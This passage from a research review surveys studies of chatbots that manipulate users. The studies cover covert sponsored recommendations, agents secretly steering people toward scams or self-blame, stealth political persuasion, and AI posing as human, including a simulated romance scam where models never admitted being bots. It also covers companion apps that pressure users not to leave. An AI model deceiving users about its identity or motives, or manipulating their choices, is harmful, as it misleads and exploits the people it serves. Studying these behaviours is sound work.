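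Of the roughly 60 participants whose chatbot displayed the "Sponsored" link, 29 said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it. More participants, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the advertising, often telling it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and the chatbot said no. The participant later complained that it had tried to mislead them with a "technically true thing". Asking a chatbot about its motives may therefore falsely reassure users.

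Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none, perhaps because some mistook the product links for sources. When a "Sponsored" link was present, they rated GPT-4o lower on every measure than when the advertisements were unlabelled, and generally described the chatbot as less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each combination of model and advertising had only about 30 users, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

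Participants became more hostile when asked about products and advertising. Many called the practice manipulative, and 22 said that advertisements or product mentions had reduced their trust in the chatbot. The questions may have encouraged some of this criticism, since people who had seen no advertisements also listed manipulation as a drawback. But participants could hardly object to advertising before they noticed it. One of the 48 people surveyed in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) worried that because people trust AI, "we often fail to notice" hidden advertisements.

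According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT's own advertisements are labelled, appear separately from the answer and don't influence it. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026 and reported in March that they had not affected its measures of consumer trust, though it gave no figures. Even if this is right, it is weak evidence about advertisements written into answers, where users can't separate the sales pitch from the advice.

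### Bad advice about purchases and personal problems

A sponsored novel does little harm, but a chatbot could also steer people towards choices that are clearly bad for them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people in imaginary situations. Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, while others considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work.

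Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, an expensive product with unnecessary features, and a cheap product whose subscription would eventually take the buyer over budget. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself.

Participants discussed their options with one of three agents, all running on GPT-4o:

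- The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help.
- The manipulative agent had a secret goal of steering the participant to one particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for succeeding, 50 for steering the participant to another harmful option and none for the good one.
- The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and points, plus a list of psychological tactics such as guilt trips, charm and urgency.

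All three agents had the results of the participant's personality test. Participants rated every option before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers treated each participant's highest-rated option as that person's choice.

| Decision and agent | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted to the good option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
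| Purchase, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchase, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchase, strategy-equipped | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problem, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional problem, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional problem, strategy-equipped | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The hidden goal greatly increased harmful shifts in both kinds of decision. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral agent in purchases, 35.8%, which would reduce the gap to around 25 points. Some of the people counted in the harmful shifts had started with one harmful option and moved to another.

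Giving an agent with a hidden goal a list of psychological tactics didn't make it more effective at changing choices. In purchases, 28.9% of participants mentioned a hidden motive when the agent had the list, compared with 13.2% when it didn't. The tactics may have made the hidden motive easier to notice, but with only about 40 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

Sabour and colleagues conclude from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. These ratings are weak evidence, because someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives. The unprompted comments are more informative, but they probably understate suspicion, since the researchers didn't ask about hidden motives. However, most of the shoppers in Salvi's study reported no bias even when asked directly.

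People shifted to harmful options less often in emotional problems than in purchases, perhaps because they relied more on their own intuition. But they rarely mentioned a hidden motive in emotional problems, and they didn't mention one significantly more often with the manipulative agents than with the neutral one. This may be because shoppers know sellers want their money, whereas it's harder to see what anyone would gain from telling someone to withdraw from a friend.

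The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a chatbot could cause such harm in everyday life. Participants had no money or friendships at stake, and the products had no names that they could look up. Someone who has known a friend for ten years would also have more reason to reject bad advice about that friend than a participant reading about an imaginary friend.

### Eight weeks of quiet political argument

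In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what participants would discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people choose. They built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

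- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It was to mention the policy at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the chatbot without these instructions.
- The single-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

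The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations. These choices should have made stealth persuasion easier than usual.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in views on basic income | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
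| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

The effect of stealth persuasion was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. Based on answers about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimate that stealth persuasion would shift a vote on the proposal by about 1 percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance, and that the overt conversation would shift it by 21 points.

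Many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's platform, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. A simple calculation gives the average effect on the people who were exposed:

effect per person exposed = effect on the whole group ÷ share exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

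This estimate assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on the 40% who never had such a conversation, and that the comparison group didn't encounter the same arguments. Velez and colleagues make a more careful estimate by counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side, and subtracting the share of the comparison group who also had one. This gives a difference in exposure of 51 percentage points and raises the effect per person to 0.068. Both estimates are less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect, so low exposure explains only part of the gap.

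### Suspicion without a loss of trust

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. But they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent a similar number of messages. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study (by 0.11 standard deviations in each case).

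These ratings don't show how many people detected the persuasion, because participants didn't have to say what the chatbot was promoting and the consent form had mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information. But the small rise in suspicion suggests that even brief arguments were somewhat noticeable.

The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive and aroused about twelve times as much suspicion of persuasive intent. People changed their views considerably even though the chatbot was fairly obviously trying to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues likewise found that a chatbot persuaded more people, and its persuasion was easier to notice, when it didn't try to hide its sales pitch.

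A chatbot that keeps bringing up one subject is likely to attract attention. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tried to avoid such obvious interruptions, and used a second model to remove closing paragraphs in which the mention of basic income seemed forced.

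### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Exposure to the stealth arguments was low, and the arguments were brief. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in the overt one. The stealth arguments also appeared while the user was working on something else, such as a money problem, whereas the overt conversation was entirely about the policy.

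A few more passing mentions didn't seem to make up for this. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. In the stealth group, the third of participants with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the views of those with more chances didn't shift more. Even 1.87 is a small number, so this doesn't show what dozens of mentions would do.

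Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately afterwards, while people in the stealth group might have last heard about basic income weeks before they were surveyed. Among those who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect per person exposed was 0.14 standard deviations, about double the overall estimate but still well below 0.36. These participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

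A separate test supports the idea that the choice of topic and the passage of time both matter. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either promoted it or gave a balanced view. The promotional version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Instructions similar to those in the main experiment had a larger effect when the researchers chose the topic.

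The overt conversation may also have seemed more persuasive than it was. Participants answered the same questions just before and just after it, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and changed their answers to match. The researchers can't distinguish this from a real change of mind. Covert influence could also be stronger than the stealth result suggests, because the instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive, and a real company could keep trying to influence users for years.

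### Why shopping may be different

The political result depends heavily on how rarely the subject came up. Only 1.8% of conversations on the platform concerned economic problems, and 4.5% concerned everyday money and work. In a large sample of American conversations with Claude, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. A chatbot with a political goal usually has to wait for a relevant conversation or steer one toward the subject.

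When someone asks a shopping chatbot for a recommendation, it can promote a product as part of its answer. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports that when the marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts, advertisements appeared for 25% to 30% of commercial queries. This rate covers advertisements rather than hidden steering, but it shows that shopping questions readily create opportunities to promote products.

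The chatbots also tried to change different things. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against a view that most of its users already held. The shopping chatbots only had to influence which book users chose from several that matched their request, and many participants apparently didn't care much which one they got. Users chose during or just after the conversation, so the effect didn't have to last for weeks. A single successful recommendation can earn a company money even if the customer's general preferences never change.

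For these reasons, the small political effect doesn't imply that hidden commercial steering would fail. But the shopping experiment can't show how well such steering would work in practice. People spending their own money may compare prices or ask a friend, and they may become suspicious after several disappointing purchases. The experiment lasted only one session, so participants had no chance to learn this way.

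Other evidence suggests that results from one topic may not apply to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A chatbot with a covert goal discussed public policy, finance or health with them, and its influence differed between topics and countries. The number of manipulative cues it used didn't consistently predict how many people it influenced. Counting suspicious phrases in a shopping chatbot's replies may therefore be a poor way to judge how much it affects sales.

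Field evidence from commerce is scarce and doesn't yet address hidden sponsorship. In *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a travel-planning company randomly varied its chatbot's tone for 282 customers over about five months. Customers bought more subscriptions when the company instructed the chatbot to be enthusiastic than when it gave no instructions about tone. They also bought more when it instructed the chatbot to be neutral and expressionless, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the difference. Small changes to a chatbot's instructions may therefore affect real purchases, but comparing shopping directly with the eight-week political experiment would require a similar test of secretly sponsored recommendations.

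## Chatbots that pose as human or feign emotion

A chatbot can mislead people about itself as well as about a product or a policy. Someone messaging a stranger online may falsely believe that the stranger is human. Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, usually know that they are talking to a program, but the app may still send messages begging them not to leave. They may find it hard to log off even if they have no false beliefs about the chatbot.

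### Picking the human in a five-minute chat

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Judges knew that exactly one of the two was a machine, and they had up to five minutes with both conversations on a split screen.

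Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them background information such as recent news. Some models were also instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The test included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 other people and 15-minute conversations. The table shows how often judges picked the chatbot as the human.

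| Chatbot | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. In a UC San Diego news release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so on their own.

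Judges correctly identified the human only 27% of the time when the chatbot was GPT-4.5 with the persona, far below chance. They must have been responding to a real difference between the chatbot and the human players, but they took it as a sign that the chatbot was human. The human players had no persona to follow, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the chatbot if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

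### Cues that pointed the wrong way

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style or the flow of the conversation.

Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways to tell a chatbot from a person, perhaps because models have learned from many texts about these topics. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't match their idea of AI. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one wrote. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently improved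 accuracy.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected judges in Finland to be better at telling the human from the chatbot, because models have less Finnish than English text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. But in 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, judges picked the human 17 times and the chatbot 16 times. In the other three, they were too unsure for their answers to count. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to tell the difference. The researchers also told the chatbot how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

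Judges explained their judgement after every answer and again at the end. In 23 of the interim judgements, they cited colloquial language, always as evidence that the writer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The chatbot's instructions, written by ChatGPT, told it to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, so the colloquial answer usually came from the chatbot.

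Knowing the person being imitated may not help much either. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot built to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of private messages. The author's friends and colleagues picked the real author over the chatbot in 13 of 20 rounds. When the chatbot was instead paired with a friend imitating the author, they picked the chatbot in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with so few rounds, only a very large difference would have been significant.

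Judges have done better in some tests. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier test in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games with a bot. They chatted with only one partner at a time, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's.

Speech and video also give people more clues than text does. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, the participants most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) collected video calls in which researchers hadn't told people they would be talking to an AI system. Some recognised it within ten seconds from its facial movements or a lag, while others said they never realised.

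### Teammates nobody had reason to suspect

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike judges in a Turing test, had not been warned that a machine was present. They put 786 participants into three-member text chats to rank survival equipment, write creatively or discuss an ethical dilemma. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents. Afterwards, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

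Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. This gap could be due to chance, and under the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicion, it would produce about 53% accuracy in a forced choice. Asking the question probably raised the false-alarm rate, since few people suspect their human teammates of being machines after an ordinary group task.

As in *RogueAI*, the conversations contained clues that people didn't use well. A statistical model could accurately separate AI agents from humans by their conversational behaviour, but participants cited quick replies, repetition or a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was human. Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling the difference.

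Participants' trust depended more on how a teammate behaved than on whether it was human or AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in AI teammates at 5.22 and in human teammates at 5.47. Among the AI agents, those instructed to be supportive scored 5.57 and those instructed to disagree scored 4.87.

People can also mistake a chatbot for a person when discussing their health. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI’s Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who had used a chatbot called HeartBot identified it as human. Those who found its messages more humanlike were more likely to do so. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show how many people would have mistaken a person for a chatbot.

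### A week with a false friend

A mistake about a teammate does little harm, but criminals also use false identities to win people's trust and take their money. In romance-baiting scams, operators spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then steer the victim into a fraudulent investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could build this trust as well as a person.

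The researchers recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for what they described as a study of online relationships. For seven days, each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent running mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent split its messages into bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, although the researchers kept the relationships platonic.

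On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for a scammer's request to join an investment platform. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust and feelings of connection, while the AI's advantage in perceived reliability wasn't statistically significant.

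In a group of 22, the compliance rates amount to about ten people for the AI and four for the human. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both apps. If everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI, it is significant (p = 0.03 by an exact test), but if nobody complied with both, it isn't (p = 0.18). The requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app.

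The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their normal work, so a professional scammer might have done better. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and some praised it as caring and a good listener, so its constant attention may explain much of its success. The study also doesn't show how many people would have stayed in touch for a week if they hadn't been required to.

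A few participants became suspicious, usually because the AI seemed to know so much. One asked whether their partner was using AI to write his replies and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI lost track of someone's name or introduced itself twice, it apologized for being forgetful, and participants accepted that. The researchers also gave the same persona to three commercial models and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in all, and none of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI.

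### Recognising the AI in hindsight

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. By then, participants had finished the conversations and about ten had installed the app, so this result should not be read as a 91% detection rate.

The reveal also made the question a forced choice, so reluctance to doubt a new friend no longer mattered. Under the bell-curve model, someone who scores 91% in a forced choice would catch 55% of AI partners if they wrongly suspected 4% of humans. They would catch about 11% if they wrongly suspected only one human in 1,000, a rate that may be closer to how people treat a new friend.

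Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once you know the answer. For example, forgetting a name may seem absent-minded until you learn that your friend is a machine, when it looks like a technical fault. This bias can explain why the signs seemed clear afterwards, but it alone wouldn't help people pick the right partner. Guessing would produce 20 correct answers out of 22 less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the conversations must have contained real evidence that participants had explained away.

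The judges in Jones and Bergen's test also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, yet they did far worse. They had minutes rather than a week, and their human partners were trying to prove they were human. Gressel's human partners were chatting during working hours, and an AI that never seemed to tire or lose interest may have been easy to pick out by contrast.

A larger experiment also found that people can feel close to an AI they believe is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students take turns answering questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, an older Google model playing invented students. When participants believed that the partner was human and the questions were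 personal, they felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones. PaLM 2's answers revealed more about its characters' invented lives and feelings than the real students' answers revealed about their own. Closeness also grew among people who were told they were talking to an AI, though it grew less.

### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

People who use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai generally know that they are talking to software. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Companies whose apps earn money from advertising or subscriptions have a reason to keep users talking. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and were more likely to do so after a longer chat.

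The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so a companion chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies deliberately or their models learned them in training.

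The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on 1,161 people. They did not test the sixth, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3% of manipulative replies. Participants chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

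| Tactic | Part of the chatbot's reply | Share of manipulative replies in apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
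| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |

(For the ratings, the neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now".)

Every tactic kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral goodbye, and fear of missing out worked best. The paper's headline result is that this tactic increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was very low because most people left at once after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, that tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

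Some of this effect may have little to do with manipulation, because all five tactics invite an answer, while "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation. A harmless question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have drawn a reply, but the researchers didn't test one. Participants who wanted to know Jessie's "one more thing" also had to stay to hear it.

### Why people answered, and what they minded

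De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, so sending another message often didn't mean they had changed their mind. About 43% replied politely. One participant offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" even after the chatbot Jessie described grabbing them by the arm. Others objected, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?"

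In the researchers' statistical analysis, curiosity explained much of the response to the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger was linked to extra messages for all five tactics but not to extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers had doubted guilt would matter after a single chat with a stranger, and someone who has confided in the same companion for a year might feel more of it.

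A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the fear-of-missing-out message worked as well after five minutes as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. The message also didn't make people expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more than a neutral goodbye did.

People who read the exchanges rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but only restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond significantly increased their intention to stop using the app or to criticise it to others. The researchers conclude that appeals to fear of missing out can prolong use without detection. The ratings suggest a slightly different conclusion, because readers recognised these appeals as manipulative when asked but didn't seem to mind them much. However, they only imagined using the app and saw the message once. A regular user who gets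 a "one more thing" message every evening may lose patience with it.

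## What users tolerate, and how trust changes once deception is known

Some people who recognised the companion apps' pleas as manipulative didn't object to them. In interviews about other kinds of misleading behaviour, some people also said they liked manipulation even when they recognised it.

### Manipulative replies that people preferred

For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios based on reported incidents. In each scenario, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral reply to the same request, without knowing that one was meant to be manipulative. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which they preferred and who was responsible. If participants saw nothing manipulative, the interviewer explained the pattern before moving on.

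People were best at recognising replies that broke an obvious rule. Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old. The same number noticed unrequested product links in an answer about bedroom lighting, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 saw manipulation in a long-winded answer to a simple coding question, and 17 saw it in inflated praise of the user's intelligence.

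Participants who missed the manipulation often took it for ordinary help, seeing long answers as thorough and praise as polite. When a chatbot congratulated a user on stopping their medication, one participant called the reply "heart-warming". Others paid little attention to how the chatbot phrased an answer as long as it contained what they needed. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge had no clear link with how much manipulation they recognised.

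Even when participants recognised a reply as manipulative, they preferred it in 57 of 310 cases (18.4%). The table shows the patterns with the highest and lowest rates and three in between.

| Manipulative pattern | Participants who recognised it | Of these, preferred the manipulative reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding the sources of training data | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Excessive flattery | 25 | 8 (32%) |
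| Building a profile of the user | 29 | 8 (28%) |
| Political slant | 27 | 7 (26%) |
| Favouring a brand | 31 | 1 (3%) |

The count for flattery is higher here than the 17 given above, probably because it includes people who recognised the pattern only after the interviewer explained it. This may also be why the paper gives two overall recognition rates, 83% and about 68%.

Participants who preferred a manipulative reply had various reasons. One liked the exact IQ estimate, although they "didn't entirely believe" it. Another thought unexpected personal questions would make a casual chat more fun. A third preferred a chatbot that summarised a paywalled article for free, while accepting that this might be bad for society. These people weren't necessarily happy to be deceived, because someone who knows that a compliment is exaggerated doesn't hold a false belief, and a free summary is useful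 wherever it comes from.

Enjoying a deceptive system is also different from trusting it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), an experiment with a physical robot, participants enjoyed a teasing, deceptive handover more than a straightforward one, but they rated the teasing robot as less reliable, less transparent and less ethical.

Some people changed their minds after seeing a more honest reply. The participant who had found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming read the neutral reply and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" They then felt deceived by the first reply. Ordinary chatbot users rarely see two replies side by side, so some of their apparent tolerance may come from having nothing to compare a reply with.

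### Why people keep using a chatbot that has misled them

Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had noticed misleading answers (*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*). Participants most often reported oversimplification (54%), followed by outdated information (47%), factual errors (40%), misleading implications (27%) and fabricated stories (16%). Half had received misleading answers while using ChatGPT for research. After noticing misleading answers, 54.1% of participants carried on using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

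The survey probably underestimates how many people stop using ChatGPT, because it only included people who had used it in the previous six months. It also excluded people who had never noticed a misleading answer.

In interviews with 12 of the participants in early 2024, four said that inaccurate or limited answers had lowered their trust in ChatGPT. Three said their trust had grown as they discovered what it was good for, including two who had started out suspicious. Others had never expected it to be right every time.

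Users can become more cautious and more trusting at the same time. Someone might learn to check every reference that ChatGPT supplies but become happier to use it for a first draft. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on the stakes, which is closer to calibrated trust than believing or doubting everything. But checking was harder on unfamiliar subjects, where one participant said they would take the answer "as the truth". Partly correct answers were also a problem, as when one interviewee asked for leading figures in marketing and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones.

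Continuing to use an unreliable chatbot can be a reasonable trade-off. A simple way to work it out is:

net benefit = time saved − time spent checking − (chance of missing an error × cost of that error)

Suppose a chatbot saves 20 minutes on a report, checking takes five minutes, and one report in 20 contains a missed error that takes an hour to fix. On average, the user saves 20 − 5 − (0.05 × 60), or 12 minutes per report. If checking took 25 minutes, the user would lose an average of eight minutes per report.

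The interviews fit this reasoning. Eight of the 12 participants used ChatGPT less for tasks at which it had failed. Three carried on as before because they used it for simple tasks where mistakes were easy to spot. In the survey, people who checked every answer were more likely to have reduced their use than those who checked sometimes, perhaps because the checking cancelled out the time saved. Or they may have checked every answer because they already distrusted ChatGPT.

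Users find it harder to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its harms when manipulation is hidden. They can estimate how often it gets dates wrong by checking some of them, but they can't easily estimate how often it has steered them towards a sponsor's product. They may decide the chatbot is worth using without knowing how much it has manipulated them.

People may also keep using a chatbot because they lack alternatives. One of Shi's participants said of a politically slanted model that "the only thing I can do is not use it". Another of Shi's participants expected advertising to be part of the business model. Some of Zhan's interviewees had other options. One had gone back to Google after initial enthusiasm, but another worked for a company that had built its own version of ChatGPT and encouraged employees to use it.

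In Shi's paired replies, participants who recognised the manipulation rejected the manipulative reply 82% of the time. This suggests that many people who put up with manipulation might switch to an equally convenient chatbot without it, although picking a reply in an interview takes much less effort than changing chatbots. A better test would offer regular users a second, equally capable chatbot that didn't manipulate them, and record how many switched.

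### Who gets the blame

When Zhan and colleagues asked who was responsible for misleading answers, 50% of survey participants chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. In the interviews, nine of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT isn't conscious and so can't deceive intentionally. One participant said that it hadn't lied to them and that they took it "as incompetence."

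Shi's participants assigned blame differently depending on what the chatbot had done. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a list of academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. People may see a false professional licence as something the company designed or allowed, and a false reference as a malfunction. In the flattery scenario, six participants blamed the user, saying people should know better than to believe such praise. One participant thought disclaimers put the company in "a grey area".

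Developers also received much of the blame in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). Their average blame rating was 78 in one experimental condition and 82 in another, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI system's rating varied much more, from 49 to 68.

People can also blame an AI system without blaming the people behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants read about real AI failures. They judged the AI's behaviour as more wrong when the failure involved a moral violation, but they didn't judge the organisation, programmers or users more harshly.

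These findings may differ because the researchers asked different questions. People asked to name the responsible party may look for whoever could have prevented the harm, while people rating how wrongly each party behaved may focus on the one that acted. Moral blame is also different from a duty to pay compensation, so a user could think a chatbot behaved badly and still expect its maker to pay.

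### Mistakes, inventions and deliberate deceit

People seem to forgive some chatbot errors more readily than others. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot making a mistake:

- It gave the wrong time for a reservation.
- It cited an article about mindfulness that didn't exist.
- It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked solving problems and working in teams. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.

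Participants then chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained what had gone wrong, and one that expressed sympathy for the trouble caused. Each came with the same successful correction.

Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured sympathy when the chatbot gave biased career advice and had no clear preference when it invented an article. They were more willing to trust its next answer after it got the time wrong than after either of the other mistakes. Yet the three mistakes didn't differ significantly in how angry participants said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. Asking people only whether they would stop using a chatbot could therefore miss a loss of trust.

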